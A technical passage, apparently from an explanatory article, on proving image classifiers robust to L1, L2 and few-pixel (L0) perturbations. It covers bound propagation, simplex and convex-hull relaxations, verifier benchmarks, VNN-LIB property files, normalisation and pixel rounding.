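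Before clipping, using the box multiplies the computed loss by the sum of the |aᵢ| divided by the largest |aᵢ|. This ratio is 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight and n if all n weights have the same absolute value, so it is 784 for a linear classifier with 784 equal weights. For the three-pixel classifier it is 6/3 = 2, so the box bound is enough to prove robustness only for δ below about 0.267, half the true limit of 0.533.

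Clipping shrinks the box, but the box still isn't useful for larger budgets, because it contains every possible image once δ reaches 1. A proof over this box for the digit 1 at δ = 5 would require the network to label every image a 1, including images of other digits.

### Bounds inside the network

The bound of −40.25 for the small network used the L1 ball only in the last step. The ReLU lines came from the intervals for the box. They are valid because the ball lies inside the box, but they are looser than necessary.

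The inputs to the first layer of ReLUs are weighted sums of the network's inputs, so the dual-norm formula applies to them directly. At the source, z₁ = 1. Its largest weight is 2, so with δ = 2, z₁ can move by at most 4 in either direction, compared with 6 for the box.

| Value | Box, ε = 2 | L1 ball, δ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ | −5 to 7 | −3 to 5 |
| z₂ | −10 to 18 | −4 to 12 |
| z₃ | −36 to 28 | −24 to 20 |
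| z₄ | 0 to 32 | 0 to 22 |
| Lower bound on f | −42 | −30 |

The same four backward steps with the new intervals give a bound of −30. This bound is exact because the input (2, 1) lies in the L1 ball and produces f = −30. Of the difference of 12 between −42 and −30, the last step accounts for only 1.75 and the tighter ReLU lines for the other 10.25.

At z₃ = 0, the upper line for h₃ exceeds the true output by 15.75 with the box intervals and by 10.9 with the L1 intervals. The weight of −2 doubles this error's effect on f. In a deeper network, loose intervals in one layer also widen the intervals in every later layer.

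The shape of the region can determine whether a ReLU stays in one state. In the two-pixel network from the Pennsylvania slides, the input to the second ReLU is x₁ − x₂, which is −0.1 at the source image. Over a box with ε = 0.1, this input ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so the ReLU can be on or off. Over an L1 ball with δ = 0.1, it ranges only from −0.2 to 0, so the ReLU is always off.

Song and colleagues run a full backward pass for each hidden node and apply the dual norm at the end. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest using their own bounding method to tighten the hidden bounds, then running it again on the output. Both options take longer than passing simple intervals forward, but they account for the region's shape at every layer.

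### When ReLUs share one budget

Even exact intervals for every hidden node lose information, because together they describe a box, which ignores how the nodes' values depend on one another. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it allows several ReLUs to take their extreme values at the same time even when the limit on the input rules this out.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, study this problem for L2 balls. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius ρ has corners at a distance of ρ√n, so enclosing the ball in the box can multiply the effective radius by √n. Their illustration is the function −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each input runs from −1 to 1, and the two upper lines give

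−½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1

as a lower bound. The constant has to be −1 to cover the corner (1, 1) of the square, but that corner isn't in the disc. For the disc, Chiu and colleagues prove that the best constant with the same weights is about −0.71.

With one modification, their proof also works for an L1 ball. The proof reduces the problem to dividing a limited amount of change among the inputs, each with its own rate of loss. Under an L2 limit, the best division involves all the inputs, but under an L1 limit, all the change goes to the input with the highest rate. In the example, each rate is ½, so the constant for the diamond is −0.5. The difference grows quickly with more ReLUs of the same kind.

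| Region, radius 1 | Constant for 2 ReLUs | Constant for 784 ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | −1 | −392 |
| L2 ball | −0.71 | −14 |
| L1 ball | −0.5 | −0.5 |

So for a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the box can make this constant up to √n times too large for L2 and up to n times too large for L1. One passage in the paper describes the L2 gain as "at least" √n, but the theorem gives √n as the maximum. Chiu and colleagues rely on experiments for other centres and deeper networks.

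SDP-CROWN gets its constants from semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can describe how unknowns vary together. Standard semidefinite verifiers become too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons, but SDP-CROWN avoids this by adding only one parameter per layer to ordinary bound propagation.

On a large convolutional MNIST network with an L2 radius of 0.3, α-CROWN proved none of 200 test images robust. Three stronger verifiers that also split cases or add further constraints also proved none, taking about five minutes per image. SDP-CROWN proved 79.5% robust in 88 seconds per image, and an attack showed that no verifier could prove more than 84%.

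This result is partly due to the choice of networks, which Chiu and colleagues had retrained to limit how fast their outputs can change. Just multiplying the limits of the separate layers proved 77% of the images robust in about a second. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% robust, compared with 36% to 41% for the three verifiers that extend α-CROWN, but it took 2.5 seconds instead of several minutes. The experiments show that the loss from treating ReLUs separately can be severe for L2, but they don't measure it for L1.

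### The L1 ball as a simplex

*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct remedy for L1, which is to divide each pixel's rise and fall by δ. This turns the rise-and-fall encoding into 2n nonnegative shares of the budget that add up to at most 1. The set of all such shares is a simplex, which generalizes a triangle to any number of dimensions. A linear layer converts the shares back into pixels, and the verifier can merge it into the network's first layer, so the only drawback is having twice as many inputs.

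The simplex has only 2n + 1 corners. One corresponds to the source image, and the others to images in which a single pixel has changed by the whole of δ. Every candidate is a weighted average of these images. Because a ReLU is convex, its output for a candidate is at most the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. This average is linear in the shares and gives a new upper bound. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it is the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU over the simplex. The corresponding relaxation over a box, which has 2ⁿ corners, needs exponentially many inequalities.

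The paper's supplement gives an example with two shares, v₁ and v₂, and the ReLU h = max(0, 2v₁ + v₂ − 1.25). The ReLU's input is −1.25 when both shares are 0, 0.75 when v₁ = 1, and −0.25 when v₂ = 1. The triangle relaxation gives h ≤ 0.75v₁ + 0.375v₂, and the simplex relaxation gives h ≤ 0.75v₁. At v₂ = 1 the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to 0.375.

The new bound also accounts for the shared budget in the last example. On the diamond of radius 1, it gives max(0, x₁) ≤ p₁ and max(0, x₂) ≤ p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the rises in x₁ and x₂. Since p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, the function −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is at least −1, which is its true minimum. The triangle lines give a looser lower bound of −1.5.

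Singh and colleagues extend the simplex to the hidden layers. ReLU outputs are never negative. Their sum is a convex function of the shares, so it is largest at a corner. In Marzari and colleagues' network with δ = 2, the largest value of h₁ + h₂ at any corner is 15, while adding the separate upper bounds gives 17. Dividing both outputs by 15 makes them shares of a new simplex. The verifier also keeps the ordinary intervals and combines the two kinds of upper bound with weights it optimises.

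The experiments measure verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The attack column shows how many images a network still classified correctly under attack, so no verifier could prove more images robust than that.

| Network | δ | Correct under attack | Triangle bound | With simplex bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
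| MNIST, wide | 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.5 | 77.0% | 17.9% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 0.2 | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

Both methods took between 0.04 and 0.06 seconds per image. They used the same hidden intervals and minimised over the same simplex in the last step, so the improvement comes from the ReLU bounds. Solving the two relaxations exactly with Gurobi took more than 70 seconds per MNIST image and raised the results only to 31.7% and 45.2%. A faster or more exact solver would therefore not help much, and closing the gap to 98.2% would require tighter relaxations or case splitting.

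The supplement adds a comparison with Active Set, a method that uses the more detailed relaxation for boxes. Active Set has to enclose the simplex in a unit hypercube at the first layer. It still reached 43.0% on the MNIST network, but took 4.45 seconds per image.

The simplex covers the L1 ball but ignores the pixel range, so some proofs may fail because of images with pixel values outside that range. As in the rise-and-fall encoding, the modeller can drop the shares that would darken a black pixel or brighten a white one. If every pixel is black or white and δ is at most 1, the remaining simplex exactly matches the part of the ball within the pixel range. Grey pixels need separate limits on their shares, and with those limits the region may no longer be a simplex.

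Text verification used simplices earlier. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) considers sentences with up to δ replaced symbols, for which independent intervals are unsuitable. It moves the point for each sentence with one replacement δ times as far from the original, then uses the convex hull of the moved points and the original. A sentence with δ replacements is the average of δ moved points, so the hull contains it.

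### L1 limits in current software

auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for bound propagation, supports CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* describes the region as `PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=0.1)`, so the norm is a setting. The library's image examples also include an L0 option, which limits the number of changed pixels.

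An L1 limit fits this interface because the last step needs only a different norm of a. But the setting alone doesn't show whether a tool clips the ball to the pixel range or replaces it with a box. The three-pixel classifier can test this. It has no ReLUs, so its linear bound is exact and the lowest margin depends only on the region.

| Region the tool uses | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
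| L1 ball within the pixel range | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| L1 ball alone | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Enclosing box within the pixel range | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Enclosing box alone | −2.0 | −4.4 |

A tool should return one of these pairs, apart from small rounding errors. This classifier has no hidden layers, so they need a separate test. In Marzari and colleagues' network with δ = 2, a tool that uses the L1 ball throughout should return −3 to 5 for z₁, and one that uses the box should return −5 to 7.

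## Changes to only a few pixels

An L1 budget tends to produce counterexamples with few changed pixels, but it doesn't limit their number. The L0 limit does. A candidate image meets an L0 limit of k if at most k of its pixels differ from the source image, and those pixels can take any value in the pixel range. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because halving every change leaves the count the same.)

If a source image has two black pixels and only one may change (k = 1), the limit permits (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which changes both pixels. The permitted set is therefore not convex, so linear constraints can't describe it exactly, even with added unknowns.

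One 0/1 unknown per pixel solves this. Let aᵢ be 1 if pixel i may change:

- xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ (1 − sᵢ)aᵢ and sᵢ − xᵢ ≤ sᵢaᵢ for every i
- a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ k

If aᵢ = 0, the first line forces xᵢ = sᵢ, and if aᵢ = 1, it only restricts xᵢ to the pixel range. A MILP solver can use this encoding, but an MNIST digit adds 784 binary variables to those for the ReLUs. The alternative is to check each set of k pixels separately, using a box in which those pixels are free and the others are fixed. A digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million triples and about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five.

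### The smallest convex set

Verifiers that need linear constraints have to use a larger, convex region. The best choice is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derived this hull in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*.

Their description divides each pixel's change by the largest change possible in the same direction. Call the result the scaled change, cᵢ:

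- cᵢ = (xᵢ − sᵢ)/(1 − sᵢ) if the pixel gets brighter
- cᵢ = (sᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ if it gets darker
- cᵢ = 0 if it stays the same

Within the pixel range, cᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 only when the pixel has gone all the way to black or white. The theorem states that the convex hull consists of the images within the pixel range for which

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ k.

An image with at most k changed pixels has at most k nonzero scaled changes, none above 1, so it satisfies the inequality. The pixel range and the inequality both define convex sets, so their overlap is convex and contains the whole hull, which proves one half of the result.

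For the other half, only the corners of the overlap need checking, because a closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its corners. A corner is a point that doesn't lie midway between two other points of the set. Suppose some pixel at a corner has changed only part of the way, so that its scaled change is strictly between 0 and 1. If the scaled changes add up to less than k, that pixel's value can go slightly up or down without leaving the set, so the point is midway between two others. If they add up to exactly k, a second pixel must also have changed part of the way, because k is a whole number. Shifting a little scaled change from the first pixel to the second, or the same amount from the second to the first, gives two points with the supposed corner midway between them. Both cases contradict the definition of a corner, so every pixel at a corner is unchanged, black or white, and at most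 k pixels have changed because the scaled changes add up to at most k.

For example, take an image of three black pixels and k = 2. The image (1, 0.6, 0.4) changes all three pixels, but its scaled changes add up to 2. It is the weighted average of two images that each change only two pixels, (1, 1, 0) with weight 0.6 and (1, 0, 1) with weight 0.4.

When a MILP solver relaxes the 0/1 encoding by letting each aᵢ take fractional values, the constraints require only that aᵢ be at least cᵢ and that the sum of the aᵢ be at most k. By the theorem, the images that satisfy these constraints form exactly the convex hull of the permitted images, so no further linear constraint on the pixels could tighten the solver's starting region without excluding a permitted image.

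### Linear constraints for the digit one

The rise-and-fall split needs only new coefficients. With xᵢ = sᵢ + pᵢ − qᵢ, the hull is

Σ(pᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) + qᵢ/sᵢ) ≤ k, where 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 − sᵢ and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ sᵢ.

The formula would divide by zero for black and white pixels, so the modeller drops qᵢ for black pixels and pᵢ for white ones. As before, a solver may return both a rise and a fall for the same pixel, which only makes the limit harder to meet.

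For the digit 1, the three pixels from the earlier example contribute the following amounts to the sum.

| Pixel | Source value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0 | p |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.5 | 2p + 2q |
| Middle of the stroke | 0.98 | 50p + 1.02q |

Brightening the last pixel from 0.98 to 1 uses one unit of the L0 limit, as much as darkening it to 0, because either change counts as one pixel.

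If every pixel in the source image is black or white, the scaled change equals the absolute change, and the hull is the L1 ball of radius δ = k within the pixel range. If some pixels are grey, the hull is smaller. For the three-pixel classifier with source image (0.9, 0.5, 0), the worst candidate at δ = 1 was (0, 0.5, 0.1), with margin −1.3. The scaled changes to its two altered pixels add up to 1.1, so it lies outside the hull for k = 1. The lowest margin over the hull is −1.1, at (0, 0.5, 0).

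The theorem holds for any box around the source image, so it also covers a combination that Dvijotham and colleagues defined in 2018, in which at most k pixels change, each by at most ε. The scaled change is then a pixel's change divided by the most that the clipped box allows. For a pixel with at least ε of room in every direction it can move, this is |xᵢ − sᵢ|/ε. If all pixels have this much room, the sum becomes Σ|xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ kε. In that case, the combined limits ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 describe the hull of all images in which at most fifty pixels change by up to 0.1 each. A pixel at 0.98 can brighten by only 0.02, and with such pixels the combined limits describe a slightly larger set than the hull.

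In a colour image, each pixel has three values, and the L0 limit usually counts the pixel once even if all three change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull then uses the largest of the pixel's three scaled changes. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *FocusBranch* that the L0 bounds in the auto_LiRPA software count individual values instead, so a single colour pixel could use up a limit of 3.

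### Three lower bounds for one node

Bound propagation can minimise a linear function directly over the images with at most k changed pixels, without the inequalities for the convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull. The verifier calculates how much each pixel could lower the function by moving to the worse end of its range, and adds up the k largest amounts. Dvijotham and colleagues gave this sum for inputs with at most k nonzero entries. Later versions assumed single-channel images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended them to any box and to colour.

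Their worked example has three pixels with values from −1 to 1, the source image (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and k = 2. The first node of the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, which is 3.95 at the source. The most that each pixel can lower this value is

- 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for the first pixel, which goes down to −1
- 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, which goes up to 1
- 7 × 1.65 = 11.55 for the third, which goes down to −1

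Over the box, all three pixels can change, so the lower bound is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12. Over the hull, only the two largest amounts are subtracted, so the bound is 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6. The third option keeps the limit on the scaled changes but drops the pixel range. The whole limit of 2 is then used on the third pixel, and the bound is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. This bound is reached at x₃ = −2.65, far below the lowest possible pixel value. The upper bounds are calculated in the same way.

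| Region | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | −12 | 12 |
| Convex hull | −10.6 | 9.55 |
| Scaled L1 set alone | −19.15 | 9.95 |

The scaled L1 set gives the worst lower bound but a better upper bound than the box. Neither of these two regions is better in general, because the scaled L1 set moves a bound by k times the largest amount, while the box moves it by the sum of all the amounts. The hull is at least as good as both. The property to prove here is that the network's output is never negative. Only the hull proves it, with a lower bound of 0.05. The lower bound is −1 over the box and even lower over the scaled L1 set.

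### Almost the same volume

The poor result for the scaled L1 set is surprising because, for images of realistic size, the set has almost the same volume as the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the scaled set's volume is kⁿ/n! times that of the box, wherever the source image lies. For n = 3 pixels and k = 2, the scaled set has 4/3 of the box's volume and the hull has 5/6, so the scaled set is 60% larger than the hull. For 784 pixels and k = 5, their formulas imply that it is larger by less than one part in 10⁷³.

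The excess consists of images in which some pixel has a scaled change above 1. For the images in which the first pixel does, subtracting 1 from its scaled change leaves a total of at most k − 1, so these images fill the same volume as a copy of the whole set shrunk to (k − 1)/k of its size in every direction. For k = 5 and 784 pixels, that is 0.8⁷⁸⁴ of the set's volume, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. This region is an extremely thin spike that reaches a scaled change of 5. The minimum of a linear function is always at a corner, and in the scaled set every corner except possibly the source image is at the tip of a spike, so the spikes' small volume does not reduce their effect on the minimum.

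Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen say that the method in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* can represent the scaled L1 set exactly, but not its overlap with the pixel range, which excludes the set's spikes.

### Images that the hull adds

The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every image the L0 limit allows, but it also contains many that the limit forbids. For a digit with a black background and k = 5, it permits ten background pixels at 0.5, or fifty at 0.1. It also permits a scaled change of 5/784, about 0.0064, in every pixel. A counterexample found in the hull may therefore have far more than k changed pixels, so they must be counted to determine whether it is real.

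For a purely linear classifier, the extra images do no harm, because the lowest margin is the same with or without them. One ReLU is enough to change that. Take two black pixels, k = 1 and the margin

0.3 − x₁ + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

which equals 0.3 minus the smaller of the two pixel values. If only one pixel changes, the smaller value stays at 0 and the margin stays at 0.3, so the classifier is robust. The hull contains (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.2. Even a complete verifier will find this image if it searches the hull.

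Bound propagation over the L0 region has the same limitation, although it never constructs the hull. Each bound it computes is the minimum or maximum of a linear function over that region, so it also holds for the hull. Success would therefore prove robustness for every image in the hull, which is impossible for a classifier like this one unless the method splits the problem into cases.

### How far the bound gets alone

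Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their bound to GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors. GPUPoly normally works with boxes, which are useless for this problem because the smallest box around the L0 region is the whole pixel range. The first experiment used k = 1 and the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. An earlier complete verifier, Calzone, had established which images were robust.

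| Dataset and network | Robust images | Proved by the new bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 61 | 0 |

Even for a single pixel, the method proved nothing on half of the networks. The last step of the calculation is exact, so the failures have two possible causes. The lines that enclose each ReLU may be too loose, or the hull may contain misclassified images that change more than one pixel. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

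The bound does much better when only some of the pixels can change. In a second test, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen drew random sets of up to 200 pixels, 500 sets of each size, and allowed at most k changes within each set, for k from 1 to 6. The new bound always proved at least as many cases as the box, and often more, especially for small k or large sets. The scaled L1 set did much worse than the hull for every k above 1. For k above 4 it also did worse than the box, even though its volume was far smaller for large sets.

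### Inside a complete verifier

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* describes CoVerD, a complete verifier. Because a box verifier can often handle many more than k free pixels, CoVerD chooses large sets of pixels such that any k pixels lie together in at least one set, then checks each set as a box. With four pixels and k = 2, for instance, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} contain all six pairs, so three checks replace six. If a check fails, CoVerD divides that set into smaller ones. If a set of only k pixels still fails, CoVerD checks it with a MILP solver.

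The box lets every pixel in a set change at once, which is more than the L0 limit allows. Replacing it with the new bound lets larger sets pass verification, so CoVerD needs fewer sets. This matters because CoVerD sometimes calls GPUPoly a million times for one image.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two versions on the largest k that CoVerD's developers had tried for each network, with a five-hour limit per image. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures leave out images on which the old version always ran out of time, so they understate the gain. ConvSmall with k = 5 had three such images, which the new version finished in 72 to 148 minutes. The new version was sometimes slower on easy cases. One non-robust image took 2.2 minutes with the old version and 20.7 with the new one, although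 both times varied with the random choice of sets.

FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, can also divide the problem by requiring a particular pixel to be among the changed ones, which leaves k − 1 changes for the others. In the three-pixel example, if the first pixel has to use one of the two changes, the largest possible loss falls from 14.55 to 1.4 + 11.55 = 12.95, and the lower bound rises from −10.6 to −9. The verifier then does the same for every other choice of pixel. If it proves one choice safe, all larger sets of changes that include that pixel are safe too.

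Deng and colleagues tested the verifiers at k = 5 on 740 cases for which no counterexample was known, with 30 minutes for each.

| Verifier | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks | Total proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| CoVerD with the new bound | 179 | 196 | 375 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 | 641 |

Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many subproblems at once on the graphics processor, which the other two can't do. The number of cases still grows quickly with k. At k = 6, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 cases, or 57%, compared with 99% at k = 4. For the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, Deng and colleagues stopped at k = 3 because the bounds were so loose that the MILP solver had to do most of the verification.

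## Stored pixels, benchmark files and rounding

A verifier receives two files, one containing the network and the other containing the property to check, including the limits on the image. The network file usually uses ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls VNN-LIB the de facto standard format for the property file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of that format.

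### The digit one as a file

After a line with the version number, the property for the digit 1 with ε = 0.1 looks like this. The three pixels come from the earlier example, and their positions are made up.

```
(declare-network digits
  (declare-input  X real [1,28,28])
  (declare-output Y real [1,10]))

; background pixel
(assert (>= X[0,0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0,0] 0.1))
; edge of the stroke
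(assert (>= X[0,14,12] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,14,12] 0.6))
; middle of the stroke
(assert (>= X[0,14,13] 0.88))
(assert (<= X[0,14,13] 1.0))
; ... 1,562 more bounds ...

(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,1])
            (>= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,4] Y[0,1])
            (>= Y[0,5] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,6] Y[0,1])
            (>= Y[0,7] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,8] Y[0,1])
            (>= Y[0,9] Y[0,1])))
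```

Indices start at zero, so X[0,14,12] is the pixel in row 15 and column 13, and Y[0,1] is the score of the digit 1. The solver searches for pixel values that satisfy every assertion. The last assertion joins the nine output queries with "or".

The declaration doesn't name a network file, so the user tells the solver which ONNX file belongs to the name "digits". The same property can then be used with any classifier whose inputs and outputs have these shapes.

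### Where an L1 limit goes

VNN-LIB has no absolute value operator, and its grammar requires every unknown to be an input, an output or a hidden value of some network. The modeller therefore can't simply add 784 deviation variables to the file above.

The list of sign patterns needs no added unknowns, but it is practical only for images with very few grey pixels.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one file, and this gives a compact solution. The modeller declares a second network that only copies its input, and uses that input for the deviation variables. With δ = 5, the additions are:

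```
(declare-network budget
  (declare-input  D real [1,28,28])
  (declare-output E real [1,28,28]))

(assert (>= D[0,14,12] (- X[0,14,12] 0.5)))
(assert (>= D[0,14,12] (- 0.5 X[0,14,12])))
; ... the same pair for the other 783 pixels ...
(assert (<= (+ D[0,0,0] D[0,0,1] ... D[0,27,27]) 5.0))
```

The dots in the last line stand for the other 781 entries, and the bounds on X now express only the pixel range. The solver checks whether some choice of values for all declared inputs satisfies the assertions. It can therefore choose D freely, and the proof for deviation variables requires nothing more. The classifier's file does not change.

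Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input. Under this version, the modeller can add layers, with up to 784 extra ReLUs, that compute the total change as an eleventh output, and then limit that output to 5. Competition benchmarks already contain similar workarounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the LinearizeNN benchmark copies the network's inputs to its outputs because its property compares the two. Roy and colleagues object to the merged network files that version 1.0 made necessary, because the solver then checks a different file from the one that runs in practice.

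It is unclear whether version 1.0 allowed a sum of pixels in an assertion. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it, so whether a sum was allowed probably depended on the tool. Version 2.0 defines which files are legal, but a tool may still not support all of it. In the 2026 competition, developers went back to version 1.0 wherever their tools didn't support a construct.

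### Regions in the competition

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 come in both versions of the format, and four of the six in the extended track exist only in version 2.0. These are the image benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues describe the input region:

| Benchmark | Images | Region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet | from one preselected pixel to an L-infinity limit on all 150,528 values |
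| Vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 1/255 |
| Challenging certified training | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 to 8/255 |
| Traffic signs | German road signs | L-infinity, radius 1 to 15 |
| MetaRoom | indoor objects | one interval per pixel, computed from tiny camera movements |
| Distribution shift | MNIST | a ball in the input space of a network that generates sheared digits |

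None of the benchmark descriptions mentions an L1 region. Those for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA and YOLO don't name a norm for the input region, and a few benchmarks have no description yet, so an L1 region is possible but unlikely. The only mention of L1 is in the YOLO description, where it is a penalty used to train the object detector.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 edition used the same two file formats. Most image benchmarks in the table have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so the preference for boxes is not new. A high rank in this competition is therefore little evidence that a tool handles L1 limits well.

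### The network's own units

The traffic-sign radii run from 1 to 15, and the others are fractions with a denominator of 255. The traffic-sign networks presumably take pixels from 0 to 255, so a radius of 1 there would be the same change as 1/255 elsewhere. The file doesn't include the units, so they are easy to get wrong.

Many MNIST networks don't take pixel values from 0 to 1 either. They expect

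z = (x − 0.1307)/0.3081,

where the two constants are the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels. Subtracting the mean has no effect on a difference between two images, but dividing by 0.3081 stretches it. A per-pixel limit of 0.1 becomes 0.1/0.3081, or about 0.325, and a total budget of 5 becomes about 16.2. The pixel range [0, 1] becomes [−0.424, 2.821].

| Pixel | Bounds on x | Bounds on z |
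| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0 to 0.1 | −0.424 to −0.100 |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.874 to 1.523 |
| Middle of the stroke | 0.88 to 1 | 2.432 to 2.821 |

If the modeller forgets to convert ε and uses 0.1 for z, the proof covers changes of only about 0.031 in the actual pixels. Forgetting to convert the pixel range is worse. A background pixel then has to be at least 0 and at most −0.100, so the region is empty. The query is therefore unsatisfiable for any network, and the verifier correctly reports that no counterexample exists. Checking that the source image satisfies its own bounds catches this mistake.

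Colour images usually have a different scale for each channel. Under an L-infinity limit, each channel simply gets its own ε, and the region is still a box. An L1 limit turns into a weighted sum. If σᵢ is the scale of the channel that value i belongs to, a change of |zᵢ − zᵢˢ| in the network's units is a change of σᵢ|zᵢ − zᵢˢ| in the image, where zˢ is the converted source image. The limit is therefore

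σ₁|z₁ − z₁ˢ| + … + σₙ|zₙ − zₙˢ| ≤ δ.

Suppose the scales are 0.2 for red and 0.25 for green and blue, and all three values of a pixel change by 0.1. In the network's units the changes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Their plain sum is 1.3, but the sum weighted by the scales gives the true total of 0.3.

With deviation variables, the weights change only the coefficients in the last inequality. A tool that accepts only a norm and a radius can't express these weights. The simplest fix, for one channel or three, is to make the conversion the first layer of the network, so every limit stays in pixel units.

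### Pixels in steps of 1/255

Because MNIST files store whole numbers, the scaled pixels are multiples of 1/255. A limit of ε = 0.1 equals 25.5 steps of this size, so a stored pixel can change by 25 steps but not 26. Every limit from 25/255 (about 0.098) up to, but not including, 26/255 therefore allows the same stored images as ε = 0.1.

A proof for real-valued pixels covers all stored images in the region, but a real-valued counterexample may not match any stored image. Take a classifier with margin 0.099 − x₁, where x₁ is a background pixel whose original value is 0. With ε = 0.1, the solver can return x₁ = 0.1, where the margin is −0.001. The brightest stored value within the limit is 25/255, where the margin is slightly positive.

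Lowering ε to 25/255 removes this false alarm without losing any stored image. An L1 budget can likewise be rounded down to a multiple of 1/255. Every corner of the resulting region is a stored image, so no further linear constraint on the pixels can shrink the region without excluding a stored image. The proof is the same as for the convex hull of the L0 images. If a pixel's value lay between two multiples of 1/255, either it could move slightly in both directions, or its change could grow or shrink slightly while a second such pixel's change did the opposite, so the image would not be a corner.

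For a linear classifier, the lowest margin over the tightened region therefore occurs at a stored image. With ReLUs, the margin can still be negative between stored pixel values even if it is positive at all of them. For example, the margin |x − 0.5| − 0.001 is negative at x = 0.5 but positive at the nearest stored values, 127/255 and 128/255, which are both about 0.002 away.

Rounding a counterexample to the nearest stored image can make it invalid, because the network may classify the rounded image correctly or the image may break the L-infinity or L1 limit. Rounding can move each of the 784 pixels by up to half the gap between stored values, which can add about 1.54 to the sum of changes. Rounding each pixel towards its source value keeps the image within both limits, though the network may still classify it correctly.

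An exact encoding must restrict pixels to whole numbers. VNN-LIB has no such constraint for a real-valued input, so the file would have to list the permitted values with "or", 26 of them for each background pixel. A MILP solver needs only one integer variable per pixel. Either way, the proof covers images that reach the network straight from an 8-bit file. Resizing an image first, for instance, can produce pixel values between whole numbers.

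### Binarized networks on the grid

Kim and Luedtke include the whole-number requirement in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. In a binarized network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden node outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Such networks use little memory and run on small embedded devices.

Their integer program has an integer variable yᵢ from 0 to 255 for each pixel, with yᵢ = 255xᵢ, and a 0/1 variable for each hidden node. It maximises an incorrect class's score minus the correct class's score. If the maximum is zero or less, the image is verified. Ties count as robust, and they can easily happen because the scores are whole numbers.

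The grid makes it easier to encode when a hidden node is off. A node is off when its input is strictly below 0, but a linear constraint can't express a strict inequality. With whole-number pixels, the weighted sum of pixels in a first-layer node changes in steps of 1/255, so it has a largest possible value below the threshold. The constraint for "off" is that the sum is at most that value.

L1 and L-infinity limits add only linear constraints to this program, while an L2 limit adds squares of the unknowns and makes it a convex quadratic integer program.

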